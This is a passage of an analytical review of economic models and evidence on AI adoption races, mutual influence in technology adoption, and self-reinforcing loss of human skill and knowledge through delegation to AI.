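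Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that actors trap one another when each gains from a harmful choice whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone refrained. A single round of this game has one equilibrium, in which everyone makes the harmful choice. Dasdan argues that AI development works this way when its payoffs meet these conditions. But Dasdan notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis also analysed arms races as a stag hunt, a game in which a state prefers restraint if it expects restraint from others. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is a stag hunt. Because the race endangers the racers themselves, there are two equilibria, one in which both states cooperate and one in which both race.

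In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show how the same race can have either structure. In their model, two AI firms each choose how fast to advance. Their profits rise with their own progress and fall with their rival's. If the leader's AI gets ahead of safety research, which moves at a fixed speed, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

In one of their examples, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2 and its rival's lowers it at a rate of 1, while safety moves at half the firms' top speed. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 1. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow at 0.5 and there is no risk. When the risk of disaster is constant, the results are:

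| Rate of disaster while AI is ahead of safety | Equilibria among the two strategies |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

Below 0.5, the risk is smaller than the extra growth from racing, so a firm would race even if its rival kept to the safe pace. Above 1, the risk outweighs everything a firm gives up by slowing down, so it would slow down even if its rival never did. Between 0.5 and 1, each firm's best choice depends on the other's. In this range, if a firm can hide its progress for long enough, racing is its better choice even though its rival will race once it finds out.

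Restraint in this model can be stable without any gradual recovery. Firms can sustain it if each would race forever once the other departed from the safe pace. Even a small departure would then end the restraint, so an observer would have no recovery times to measure.

Most everyday delegation resembles the top row. An insurer that lets AI assess claims does not risk a disaster that would end all insurers' profits, so fear of such a disaster gives it little reason to hold back, even if its rivals do. Military delegation may be different because mistakes could be far more dangerous, but some governments already treat speed as more important. In a January memo on its AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026) told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system does what its users intend. The memo calls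 for giving the forces the newest models within 30 days of their public release. It also mentions building on a lead over adversaries, which would be a reason to adopt AI even if they held back.

People seem to respond to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The opponent's actions, the fear of falling behind and the player's own early moves all influenced choices. Responding to rivals could produce two stable outcomes, but only if the response is strong enough, as in the market models.

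*Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests that once AI sets the pace of business, firms may need more AI just to keep up. That would be strategic complementarity, which could produce two stable states if strong enough. It warns that essential infrastructure may also become impossible to separate from AI without risking collapse, which would make delegation a ratchet.

But if delegating is profitable whatever rivals do, competition leads to a single stable outcome, even if that outcome is bad. Delegation rises as AI improves, and after a setback it returns to its path without a period of slower recovery. A temporary pause would reduce delegation only while the pause lasted. In a race with two stable outcomes, a pause that gave rivals confidence in one another could be enough to move them to the better one.

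## Do organizations adopt AI because others do?

Most of these models apply only if organizations respond to one another's choices. This is hard to show because similar organizations often make the same choices independently. The best evidence comes from digital payments, where a cash shortage in India and layoffs in Costa Rica changed how many people around a shop or a worker used a payment app. The evidence for AI is much weaker.

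### The reflection problem

Adoption rates alone don't show whether organizations adopt AI because others do. Suppose 30% of hospitals in one city and 60% in another use AI for scheduling. If hospitals ignore one another, all of these adopters had their own reasons. But if every ten-percentage-point rise in a city's use persuades another 5% of its hospitals, only 15% and 30% needed reasons of their own, and influence doubled those figures to the same 30% and 60%.

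A group's behaviour is made up of its members' behaviour, so a correlation between the two is weak evidence that the group influences its members. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem in 1993. A person and their mirror image also move together, and an observer who doesn't know how mirrors work can't tell which one causes the other to move.

Shared conditions also make it harder to tell whether organizations adopt because others do. Crouzet, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics and Technology Diffusion*, found that Indian shops were more likely to accept mobile payments in districts with younger populations, because young customers use them more. Shops in such a district would adopt together even if they had no influence on one another. Organizations also choose their surroundings, as when technology firms move to a city that already has many, so neighbors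 may adopt together because they were already alike.

To get around these problems, researchers look for an event that changes what others do without directly changing the organization's own reasons to adopt.

### Why Indian shops kept joining after the cash came back

On the evening of November 8, 2016, the Indian government announced that the country's two highest-value banknotes would be void at midnight. They made up 86.4% of the value of cash in circulation, and banks could not hand out replacements fast enough, so cash stayed scarce until about the end of January. *Shocks and Technology Adoption* (Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti, 2023) tracks shops' use of the country's largest mobile payment app during this period. The app was free for small shops, which needed only a phone and a bank account to use it.

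The shortage was worse in some districts than in others. New notes went first to banks that ran official cash stores, an arrangement that had existed for decades. Where these banks held a smaller share of local deposits, people waited longer for cash. After allowing for differences in deposits, population and access to banks, Crouzet and colleagues found that the number of shops using the app rose by an extra 20%, and the value of payments by an extra 55%, where exposure to the shortage was one standard deviation higher.

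New shops also kept joining at a higher rate in the exposed districts through the spring, when cash was plentiful again. The trouble of setting up the app can't explain this, because it would only give existing users a reason to stay. The response was also stronger near cities where many shops had used the app before the shortage. For every 50 kilometres from such a city, the increase in the value of payments was about 19% smaller. Distance did not predict changes in the use of mobile phones, bank accounts or online loans, so general enthusiasm for technology is an unlikely explanation.

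This is strong evidence of mutual reinforcement: customers had more reason to use the app when more shops accepted it, and shops had more reason to accept it as more customers used it. It is weaker evidence of two stable levels, because the logistic equation, which has only one, produces similar patterns. Under that equation, if a temporary shortage raises the share of users from 1% to 2%, about twice as many shops join each month afterwards, and districts that start with more users gain more new ones.

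Another result points more directly to a tipping point. When Crouzet and colleagues divided districts into five groups by exposure to the cash shortage, the extra adoption was mostly in the two most exposed groups, and the other three differed little from one another. Adoption may have faded after a small shortage but lasted after a large one. But a mild shortage may also not have troubled shopkeepers enough to make them look for an alternative to cash.

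In the model fitted to the data, the app earns a shop 2.6% less than cash if no other shop uses it and 3.6% more if all do. The model has a unique equilibrium, meaning that the supply of cash and the current number of users fully determine shops' choices. This does not rule out two stable levels of adoption, because where a district ends up still depends on where it starts. In a simulation with similar values, districts spent most of their time near zero or near full adoption.

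However, the model treats all shops as identical, which makes two stable levels easier to obtain. The gap between 2.6% less and 3.6% more is about 6.2% of a shop's earnings from cash. Under the condition for adopters who permanently differ, an effect of this size could not support two stable levels if shops' own gains from the app had a standard deviation above about 3% of those earnings, and real shops could easily differ by that much.

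Crouzet and colleagues estimate that adoption by May would have been about 45% lower if shops had not influenced each other. Even if attitudes to cash took eight months to recover, this influence would account for about a quarter of the increase. The length of the shortage also mattered, because shops in the model reconsider only about once every six months. If replacing the notes had taken one month instead of three, the share of shops using the app would have risen by about 1 percentage point instead of 6.5.

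### What happened when Costa Rican workers changed jobs

Costa Rica's central bank launched the payment app SINPE Móvil in 2015, and by 2021 more than 60% of adults used it, mostly to send one another money. *Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2023) studied workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Some found work at firms where many colleagues had the app, and others at firms where few did.

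Among about 17,700 workers who did not yet have the app, moving to a firm where the share of users was ten percentage points higher raised the chance of adopting it within six months by about 3.5 points. Among 1,554 workers who already used it, the same difference raised the number of payments they made by roughly 10%. Workers who moved to firms with a smaller share of users made fewer payments. People don't forget how to use an app when they change jobs, so learning from colleagues can't be the whole explanation.

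The workers did not move to their new firms at random, and keen users of the app may have looked for jobs among similar people. Alvarez and colleagues reduce this problem by controlling for changes in pay, when existing users adopted the app, and how much staff at both firms had used it.

As in the urn model with replacement, two stable levels would require a response of more than one point to a one-point rise in use. The average response here was about a third of a point. This estimate covers only colleagues over six months, and total influence was probably larger because people also use the app to pay relatives and neighbours. It is also an average, whereas the condition applies where the response is steepest.

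In the theoretical model, adoption can become almost universal if everyone expects others to join, or stay at zero if nobody does. However, Alvarez and colleagues demonstrate these two outcomes with a higher adoption cost than the one they fitted to Costa Rica, and at a lower cost the outcome without adoption disappears. Whether both outcomes are possible therefore depends on cost as well as on the strength of influence.

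Evidence from Mexico also suggests that customers and shops reinforce each other's adoption of card payments. Between 2009 and 2012, the government gave debit cards to a million poor households. *Financial Technology Adoption* (2024) finds that small shops responded by installing card terminals, which led to a 21% increase in card adoption by other consumers. This doesn't establish that both low and high card use could have lasted under the same conditions.

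These results probably overstate how much one organization's adoption of AI will influence another's. A payment app is useless if nobody else has it, but an insurer can use AI to assess claims even if no other insurer does. AI agents that negotiate or exchange orders with other firms' agents would be more like payment apps.

### Colleagues and neighbours

Influence between co-workers should be easier to study, because an employer can decide who gets an AI tool. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. To see whether Copilot's effects differed when more of a worker's close colleagues also had access, the researchers split workers at the median, where 11.9% of close colleagues had a licence. Even above the median, the average share was only 37%, and many workers had just one colleague with access. The researchers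 acknowledge that the design may have been unable to detect effects on teams. They also measured changes in how people worked, such as in their meetings and editing, not whether they persuaded one another to use AI.

A better experiment would give Copilot to a tenth of the members in some teams and most members in others, with teams assigned at random, then offer it to everyone else and count who accepted. Because of the random assignment, neither sorting nor shared conditions could explain a consistent difference in acceptance between the two groups of teams.

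Neighbouring firms can appear to copy each other's adoption of AI because they hire from the same labour market. In Schubert's study, firms under pressure from nearby employers to offer remote work later advertised more jobs that mentioned generative AI. Two such firms might adopt AI around the same time without either knowing that the other had.

The type of work is an even more basic shared condition. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) finds that an occupation's suitability for generative AI strongly predicts whether European workers use it, even after accounting for their skills, computer use, industry and workplace characteristics. Consultancies might therefore adopt AI at about the same time simply because their consultants do similar work.

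Each kind of link between organizations has its own shared conditions, and calls for a different test:

| Link | How one could influence the other | Why both might adopt anyway | An event that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier and customer | The customer's AI works better with a supplier that uses it too | Both use software whose maker adds AI | A foreign parent company orders only the customer to adopt |
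| Competitors | A firm fears losing sales to a rival that has AI | A new model suits the work they both do | A subsidy reaches only one of them |
| Neighbouring firms | Staff change jobs and bring their habits with them | Both face the same shortage of workers | A mass layoff sends AI users to some firms and not others |
| Government agencies | One agency's experience reassures another | The same order or contract covers both | An order covers only one of them |

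### Do banks gain from one another's AI?

*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that American banks become more profitable when connected banks adopt AI, an effect it calls strategic complementarity. It also warns that large banks are becoming "algorithmically coupled", so a fault in a widely used model could harm many of them at once.

In this study, a bank counts as an adopter in any quarter when its filing with the securities regulator contains at least one of a set of terms. These include "ChatGPT" and "large language model", but also "digital transformation" and "algorithmic trading", which need not involve generative AI. The measure captures what banks write about, which may differ from what they have delegated to AI. Banks are "connected" if they have similar total assets or, in another version, nearby headquarters. They need not do business with each other or use the same AI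 supplier.

The main estimate compares banks of similar size. A bank's return on equity (profit per dollar of shareholders' money) would be about 0.7 percentage points higher if all of its connected banks mentioned AI than if none did, before counting further feedback between banks. The average return was 10.8%. For the largest quarter of banks, the estimated effect is 3.1 points. When connections depend on location, the estimates are only 1.2 to 1.4 times their standard errors, which is too uncertain to establish an effect.

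The data also have problems. The paper lists 24,270 observations for all banks together, for the large banks alone and for the small banks alone, and these numbers can't all be right. Its summary of the data contains only 13,777 figures for return on equity.

Shared conditions could explain the result even if the data were sound. The analysis removes shocks that affect all banks equally in a given quarter, but not shocks that mainly affect banks of a certain size. In March 2023, for instance, the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank put pressure on other mid-sized banks, just as generative AI began to appear in bank filings. Kikuchi also acknowledges that banks may adopt AI because they are already doing well.

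A more basic problem is that the study measures how other banks' AI affects a bank's profits, not whether it makes the bank more likely to adopt. Strategic complementarity requires a bank to gain more from its own AI when others have it. Kikuchi estimates an equation in which a bank's gain from its own AI is the same however many others have adopted, so the result cannot show whether that gain rises as others adopt. In the AI layoff trap, too, other firms' choices change a firm's profit but not its gain from automating.

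A separate part of the study estimates that adopting AI initially lowered a bank's return on equity by 4.3 percentage points. The estimate is based on only ten adopting banks, but if it is right, a bank that copied its more successful neighbours would have had little reason to copy their use of AI.

### When agencies adopt together

Government agencies can also adopt AI because they are ordered to. A central mandate applies to all of them at once, so adoption doesn't depend on reaching a tipping point. The US Department of War's January memo on adopting AI quickly is an example.

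Shared purchasing can have a similar effect even if no one orders agencies to adopt AI. Suppose a central office signs a contract that lets every agency use the same AI system at a fixed price. The contract reduces the cost and legal work for all agencies on the same day, but each still has to finish its own budget and security reviews. If most reviews take about a year and a few are much quicker or slower, adoption will follow an S-curve even though no agency copied another.

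However, if the contract price falls as more agencies join, each new user gives the others a stronger reason to adopt, which is strategic complementarity. A shared platform can have the same effect if agencies use it to exchange data or reuse one another's security reviews. Even then, the platform may be worthwhile to every agency from the start, in which case they all join and there is no second stable level at which nobody uses it.

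Agencies may also copy one another directly. If a court accepts one agency's use of AI in benefit decisions, other agencies face less legal risk. An order that covers only some agencies would help researchers measure this influence. Among the agencies it doesn't cover, they could compare those that work closely with covered agencies to those that don't.

If the order later lapsed, researchers could check whether new agencies kept adopting AI, as new users in India kept joining after the shortage had ended. Continued use by agencies that had already adopted it would be weaker evidence of influence between agencies, because a ratchet alone could produce it.

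### How strong would influence have to be?

In a 2026 model of technology adoption across an economy, Alvarez and Buera show that strong complementarities can trap the economy at low adoption. They also describe an "abundance trap", in which an economy keeps technologies it would do better to dismantle. A temporary policy can be enough to move the economy out of either trap.

Bisin, Moro and Topa (2011), in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, show how to estimate whether social influence is strong enough to make several outcomes possible. They apply Brock and Durlauf's conformity model to smoking among American teenagers and add the influence of friends to that of the whole school. Estimating the model directly would be slow, because a computer would have to find every level at which a school's smoking rate could settle for each combination of values it tried. They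 instead assume that the school's actual smoking rate is one of those levels. They find the strengths of influence and personal motives that best explain individual students' choices at that rate, and only then calculate where else the rate could have settled.

In simulations of 41 schools, 40 had more than one possible level of smoking. On average, smoking was about 15% higher than if every school had settled at its lowest possible level. Influence itself mostly discouraged smoking, which would have been about three times as common without it.

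This method does not solve the problem of shared conditions. Bisin and colleagues deliberately set aside the possibility that smokers choose other smokers as friends (sorting), or that something else affects a whole group. Either could make influence look stronger than it is, so some of the 40 schools might have had only one possible level of smoking. They mention preliminary results from later work in which sorting made little difference to the estimates.

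An experiment could deal with both problems for AI. Suppose two regions have similar hospitals, and a lottery gives half the hospitals in one region free use of an AI system. After a few years, 40% of all hospitals in that region use it, against 10% in the other region. Hospitals without the free offer face the same price in both regions, so a difference between them should come from influence. In the conformity model, its strength is:

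bJ = ln(odds with the lottery / odds without it) / (4 × difference in regional share)

The odds are the share of hospitals without the free offer that use AI divided by the share that do not, and the regional shares differ by 0.3. If 16% of the hospitals without the offer use AI in the lottery region, compared with 10% in the other, bJ is about 0.45. That would be clear evidence of influence, but the influence would be less than half as strong as two stable levels require. For bJ to exceed 1, use among hospitals without the offer in the lottery region would have to be above about 27%.

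## Can loss of human skill make delegation self-sustaining?

Delegation could reinforce itself even if organizations ignored one another. People who hand work to AI get less practice, so their skill fades, AI looks better by comparison, and they hand over more. Losing skill can create a trap only if it leads to more delegation.

### How skill loss creates two stable states

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who faces many similar tasks. Let H be the learner's skill, A the AI's skill and D the delegation share, all between 0 and 1. Skill changes as follows:

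dH/dt = H(1 − H)[(1 − D)(1 − H) − fDH]

The first term in the square brackets is what the learner gains from mistakes on the tasks they don't delegate. The second is forgetting, which grows with the delegation share D, and f is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. If D is fixed, skill settles at (1 − D)/(1 − D + fD). With f at 2, a learner who delegates 20% of tasks ends up with a skill of 67%, and one who delegates half ends up with 33%. Each delegation share has only one stable level of skill, and a learner who stops delegating recovers fully.

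Now let delegation respond to performance:

dD/dt = kD(1 − D)[(1 − H)² − (1 − A)²]

Here (1 − H)² is the average cost of the learner's errors and (1 − A)² is the cost of the AI's, so delegation grows whenever the AI does better. The constant k sets how quickly the learner reacts. This second equation produces two stable states, one with full skill and no delegation, the other with full delegation and no skill. At the saddle, the learner is exactly as good as the AI and delegates just enough to stay that way:

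D = (1 − A)/(1 − A + fA)

If the AI's skill is 0.5, the saddle is at 33% delegation. A learner with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 30% of tasks will gradually take them all back, but one who delegates 36% will end up delegating everything. More skilled learners can delegate more and still recover, so beginners are the most vulnerable.

The recovery rate follows from the second equation. Near full skill and zero delegation, the learner's errors cause almost no loss, so a small burst of delegation decays at the rate k(1 − A)². The table uses f = 2 and k = 3, as do most of Huang and Vishnoi's illustrations.

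| AI's skill | Delegation share at the saddle | Recovery rate | Time until a burst of delegation halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 18% | 0.27 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 0.12 | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.03 | 23 |

As AI improves, recovery slows and a smaller burst of delegation is enough to trap the learner. An observer would have to track delegation to see this, because skill lost without any delegation recovers equally fast however good the AI is. A gap of 10 percentage points then takes about 11 units of time to halve, and a gap of 5 points takes about 21. The smaller gap takes longer because people in this model learn from their mistakes, and they make few when they are near full skill.

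The high-skill state lasts as long as A is below 1 because the model assumes a fully practised person performs perfectly. If AI outperforms even the most practised people, delegation grows regardless of anyone's skill, and full delegation is the only stable state. This could happen before AI makes fewer mistakes than experts, because Huang and Vishnoi's measure of performance can include time and effort.

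### Does it help if people learn from AI or guide it?

One objection is that people can learn by studying what AI produces. When Huang and Vishnoi add this learning to the model, skill in the high-delegation state rises, but the state still exists. If learning from AI is as strong as forgetting, a person who delegates everything to an AI with a skill of 0.9 keeps a skill of 0.45.

Another objection is that skilled people get better work out of AI, so they have a reason to stay skilled. If the quality of AI-assisted work depends equally on the user's skill and the AI's, the saddle does not move, but the recovery rate near full skill falls by three quarters. Skilled people now do almost as well with AI as they do alone, so they have less reason to stop delegating. Beginners get less from AI and are slower to rely on it.

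Making delegation slightly less attractive has a large effect. Suppose total failure on a task counts as a loss of 1, and each delegated task carries a charge of 0.08. People then delegate to an AI with a skill of 0.9 only as much as they would to one with a skill of 0.7 without the charge. The saddle moves from 5% to 18%, and recovery becomes nine times as fast.

No data yet support or contradict the prediction of two stable states. Huang and Vishnoi show how to estimate the model's parameters, but only with made-up data. They recommend testing people without AI on randomly chosen tasks, because people who delegate their hardest tasks will look more skilled than they are if judged only on the tasks they still do themselves. If people on opposite sides of the estimated boundary ended up with similar levels of skill, that would be evidence against the model.

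The model also describes only one person. A firm whose staff have lost a skill could hire people who still have it, as long as other employers have not delegated the same work.

### How social pressure shrinks the safety margin

The model of Park and colleagues describes a whole population and includes social pressure, so it combines skill loss with the influence of other people's choices. With K as AI's capability, their equations are:

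dH/dt = a(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

dD/dt = gD(1 − D)(K − H) + uD²(1 − D)

The constants a and b set the speed of learning and forgetting, g is how strongly people respond to the gap between AI's capability and their own, and u is social pressure. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people relearn a skill they have lost completely. When K is below 1, both full skill without delegation and full delegation without skill are stable.

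The saddle between them is easy to find when K is close to 1. Let c be forgetting relative to learning (b/a) and s social pressure relative to responsiveness (u/g). At a small delegation share D, skill holds steady when the gap to full skill, 1 − H, is about cD. Delegation holds steady when people's remaining advantage over AI, H − K, equals sD. Adding the two gives 1 − K, so at the saddle:

D ≈ (1 − K)/(s + c)

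Forgetting and social pressure add together in the denominator, so each makes the other more dangerous. The next table uses K = 0.85 and Park and colleagues' baseline values, which give c = 0.6 and s = 1. Its entries are exact solutions of the equations with ε ignored.

| Included in the model | Delegation share at the saddle | Recovery rate at zero delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Skill loss only | 20% | 0.075 |
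| Social pressure only | 15% | 0.075 |
| Both | 9% | 0.075 |
| Both, with social pressure doubled | 6% | 0.075 |

The recovery rate is the same in every row because it equals g(1 − K). Social pressure barely affects the rate because it is multiplied by D², which is negligible when hardly anyone delegates. Skill loss doesn't affect the rate either, because people near full skill still outperform the AI. Two professions could therefore recover equally fast from a small burst of delegation, even though one would tip at 20% and the other at 6%. In the conformity model, however, influence slowed recovery because some organizations delegated even in the low state and others reacted to them.

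### Why simulated skill collapses before K reaches 1

Park and colleagues put the critical level of AI capability, K, at about 0.85. In their simulations of 100 people, average skill stays above 80% while K is below 0.80, then drops to 59% at 0.85 and 16% at 0.90. Yet in their equations, the state with full skill and no delegation remains stable until K reaches 1, where it meets the saddle point.

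They explain the difference by random fluctuations that push people over the saddle early. Randomness cannot be the whole explanation, because they report the same threshold in the equations without it. The starting point probably matters too. Their simulated people begin with about 80% skill and 10% delegation. At K = 0.85, with the listed values, the saddle is at 94% skill and 9% delegation, so the group starts with less skill and more delegation than at the saddle and would slide into full delegation even without randomness. A group that started with 95% skill and 2% delegation would keep its skill at the same K.

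This calculation can't reproduce 0.85 exactly, because the simulations also include AI outages and a limit on the range of tasks AI can do, which the two equations leave out. But it suggests that 0.85 depends partly on how skilled the simulated people were at the start and how much they delegated. A profession with well-practised members and little delegation might be safe at a higher K, and one that already delegates a lot might not be safe even at 0.80.

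Park and colleagues estimated K for real systems by dividing AI's scores on four benchmarks by experts' scores. The ratio averaged 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. They treat these averages as upper bounds because benchmarks may overstate how well AI does real work.

Their claim that lost skill is practically irrecoverable looks too strong. They say that people with no skill left would need about 2,000 time steps without AI to regain half of full skill. Solving their equation with the same values gives about 92 steps, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Under full delegation, skill halves in about 23 steps. People stay dependent mainly because they keep delegating, since AI outperforms anyone who is out of practice. A long enough period without AI could end their dependence.

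Shorter interruptions help less. In the simulations at K = 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks themselves preserved 92% more skill, but average skill still rose only from 16% to 31%.

### What school test scores can show

Park and colleagues' main evidence comes from PISA, an international test of school students. They fitted the skill equation to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using each country's internet adoption as the delegation share. With three parameters, the equation accounted for 94.6% of the variation in scores. Separate straight lines for each country accounted for 98.1% but used 30 parameters, and the skill equation did better on a standard measure that penalizes extra parameters.

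The fit is consistent with the idea that relying on technology erodes skill. However, it can't show that lost skill leads to more delegation, because the researchers supplied the delegation share, D, as an input. With D given, the skill equation has one stable level, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model, so even a perfect match to the scores would not be evidence of a tipping point. Internet adoption is also a crude proxy for delegating mathematics to a machine, and Park and colleagues accept that the data do not establish cause.

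They also fitted the forgetting rate to studies of students, doctors, navigators and pilots. Each fit used one measurement and adjusted one number in the model, so a close match was almost guaranteed.

Park and colleagues concede that the evidence does not yet support a tipping point, but they propose two tests. If one exists, skill should drop suddenly as AI improves, and people who have lost most of their skill should fail to recover it at the normal pace when AI is taken away.

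### Could people put their effort into other skills?

People who stop practising one skill may get better at another. An accountant who no longer adds up columns of figures can spend the time advising clients. Park and colleagues tested this with a version of the model that has two skills and a fixed amount of time. If AI takes over the first skill and people spend all the saved time on the second, their average skill ends up modestly higher than before. But if AI is highly capable at both, both skills collapse.

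The answer therefore depends on how quickly AI acquires the skills that people move to. A model with two fixed skills leaves out new kinds of work, such as checking what AI agents have done. Huang and Vishnoi's two-skill version does not settle the question either, because it uses a single delegation share for both skills, so a learner cannot delegate one to practise the other.

AI might even cause people to learn more. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a junior researcher who chooses between a quick project with an immediate reward and a long one with a larger, later reward. The researcher has a chance of becoming skilled only when working without AI. Resisting an immediate reward takes self-control, which becomes disproportionately harder as the reward grows.

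Suppose success on the quick project is worth 1 and success on the long one is worth 5. An unskilled researcher succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI, and a skilled one always succeeds. The cost of self-control is 5 times the square of the immediate reward given up. The best average payoffs per period are then:

| | Stay unskilled | Be skilled |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.2 | 1.0 |
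| AI available | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Without AI, the unskilled researcher does long projects, which are worth 2 on average, but resisting a quick reward of 0.4 lowers the payoff by 0.8. Becoming skilled would raise the quick reward to 1 and make it harder to resist, so the researcher prefers to stay unskilled. AI raises the unskilled researcher's quick reward from 0.4 to 0.8, and resisting it now lowers the payoff by 3.2. Learning becomes more attractive than staying unskilled, and a patient researcher learns.

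The researcher becomes skilled but is worse off than before AI arrived, and now does only quick projects. This happens only if the researcher is patient and finds self-control moderately difficult. In other cases, the researcher uses AI for the long project and learns nothing, or gives up on the long project and does the quick one with AI.

In the same model, two equally talented people can also stay at different levels of skill. Suppose self-control takes no effort, the long project is worth 2, and the chances of success are as before. A skilled researcher earns 2 per period and an unskilled one with AI earns 1.6. If researchers value the next period less than two thirds as much as this one, the unskilled one will not give up AI for long enough to learn, while the skilled one keeps the skill. Each person's lasting level of skill therefore depends on their history, even though neither copies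 anyone and the effects of practice never fade gradually. Because each researcher picks the better option every period, there is no slow recovery to observe.

### When shared knowledge runs down

Learning also produces knowledge that other people can use. A programmer who solves an unusual problem may post the solution, and a doctor who works out a diagnosis may teach it to colleagues. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies what happens to this shared knowledge when AI gives people advice tailored to their situation.

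In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. Effort produces some of each, but people make the effort only for the sake of their own case. The more accurate AI's advice about that case becomes, the less effort they make, and the less they add to general knowledge. Let X be the precision of general knowledge, E what this period's effort adds, and v how much the world changes before the next period. The precision in the next period, X′, follows from:

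1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + v

When general knowledge, X, is small, changes in the world destroy about vX² of it each period. People's effort must replace that amount to keep X steady, but the reward for effort is roughly proportional to the square root of X, because people need general knowledge to use the results. If effort, E, responds to this reward with an elasticity of n, meaning that a 1% smaller reward reduces effort by about n%, then E is proportional to X^(n/2).

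The critical elasticity is therefore 4. If X falls to a quarter of its level, the loss per period falls to a sixteenth. With an elasticity of 3, new knowledge falls only to an eighth, so X can recover. With an elasticity of 5, new knowledge falls to a thirty-second, and X keeps shrinking towards zero.

Above 4, general knowledge can have two stable levels, zero and a high one, with an unstable level between them. As AI's advice gets more accurate, the high level and the unstable level move closer together until they merge and disappear at a fold. Knowledge recovers more slowly from disturbances as it nears that point, and beyond it, knowledge falls to zero from any starting level. Below 4, more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge, but the only stable level is above zero, so knowledge doesn't get trapped at zero.

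An elasticity above 4 would mean that effort responds very strongly to reward. At exactly 4, halving the reward would cut effort by about 94%. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical and do not estimate the elasticity. They note that minimum years of training, as in medicine, would make effort less elastic. They also cite evidence that programmers have posted less on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow since AI began to answer their questions. Their model predicts a fall like this whether the elasticity is above or below 4, so this evidence can't establish whether a trap exists.

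They propose limiting how accurate AI's advice can be, if necessary after a period with no AI advice so that knowledge can recover. The best limit may be uncomfortably close to the fold, the accuracy at which knowledge collapses. In very large communities with an elasticity above 4, it approaches a level between 80% and 100% of that accuracy.

### Experienced people and AI as sources of knowledge

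Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that everyone in this model belongs to a single generation of identical learners. Real communities include experienced people who teach and correct others because they care about those people or about their own reputations. Better AI advice would not remove these motives. Robbins compares these teachers to grandmothers, whom anthropologists credit with helping children survive and lengthening human lifespans. If such people keep adding to general knowledge, it can't fall to zero.

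Acemoglu and colleagues reach the same conclusion about knowledge that AI produces by itself. Such production is most plausible in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the results. With any steady supply of new knowledge, zero is no longer a stable level of knowledge.

But if general knowledge had two stable levels before, a small supply only moves the lower one from zero to just above zero, and people can still get stuck there. A large enough supply would remove the lower level. Neither Robbins nor Acemoglu and colleagues estimate how large the supply is.

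The knowledge that experienced people supply also depends on earlier learning, so if AI discourages beginners today, there will be fewer experts to teach the next generation. In Enrique Ide's model of entry-level automation, which Acemoglu and colleagues cite, beginners learn much of what they know by working alongside experts, and automating entry-level tasks interrupts this. Overlapping generations could therefore delay a collapse by decades without preventing it. Knowledge that AI produces does not depend on human careers in this way, so it is the stronger reply where it is good enough.

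### A trap in personal support

People can also replace the support they used to get from friends and family with AI. Wang, in *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance*, divides a population into people who rely mainly on other people, casual users of AI support, and people who depend on it. Relational capital, the availability and quality of human support, has much the same role as skill. It grows when people rely on one another and declines as they turn to AI. When it is low, more people start using AI and fewer dependent users stop.

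Adoption depends on how many new users each user brings in while human relationships are intact. When this number is below 1, a small group of AI users shrinks to zero. But in Wang's example, a second stable state appears through a fold bifurcation once the number reaches about 0.69. At 0.85, 48% of people in this state are dependent on AI, 26% use it casually, and relational capital is at 29% of its maximum. The saddle between the two stable states is at about 9% dependent and 12% casual.

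The recovery rates below describe the state in which everyone relies on people. They follow from Wang's equations and example values.

| New users per user | Is there also a high-reliance state? | Recovery rate | Time until a small disturbance halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | no | 0.18 | 4 |
| 0.69 | just about to appear | 0.11 | 6 |
| 0.85 | yes | 0.05 | 13 |
| 0.95 | yes | 0.02 | 40 |
| 1.00 | yes | 0 | never, at this rate |

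Recovery in the people-centred state slows steadily as the number of new users per user rises, with no unusual change at 0.69, the fold where the trap appears. Someone who watched only that state couldn't tell when a large shock had become able to push the population into the high-reliance state. A population in the high-reliance state stays there until the number of new users per user falls below 0.69, and its recovery also slows as the number approaches that point.

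Wang chose the values to illustrate the mechanism and did not fit them to data. These values make the feedback very strong. When relational capital is gone, each user brings in about 13 new users instead of 0.85. If that number stayed below 1 even then, there would be no trap, and the population would always return to human support.

Social contact can remove the people-centred state even if AI and individual friendships don't change. Wang simulates 30 small groups in two communities, using the value of 0.85 within each group. An isolated group recovers from a small amount of AI use. When the groups also influence one another, the value for the whole network rises to about 1.13, and a few users in one community are enough to move both communities into the high-reliance state.

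## How hard is it to take work back from AI?

Models of skill loss predict that people who delegate too much to AI could get stuck. A fall in skill isn't enough to show this hysteresis, because people may still be able to go back to doing the work themselves. Most experiments have tested people soon after they used AI, and few have tested them months after they gave it up. There is also evidence from companies, several of which have publicly reconsidered their decisions to replace staff with AI.

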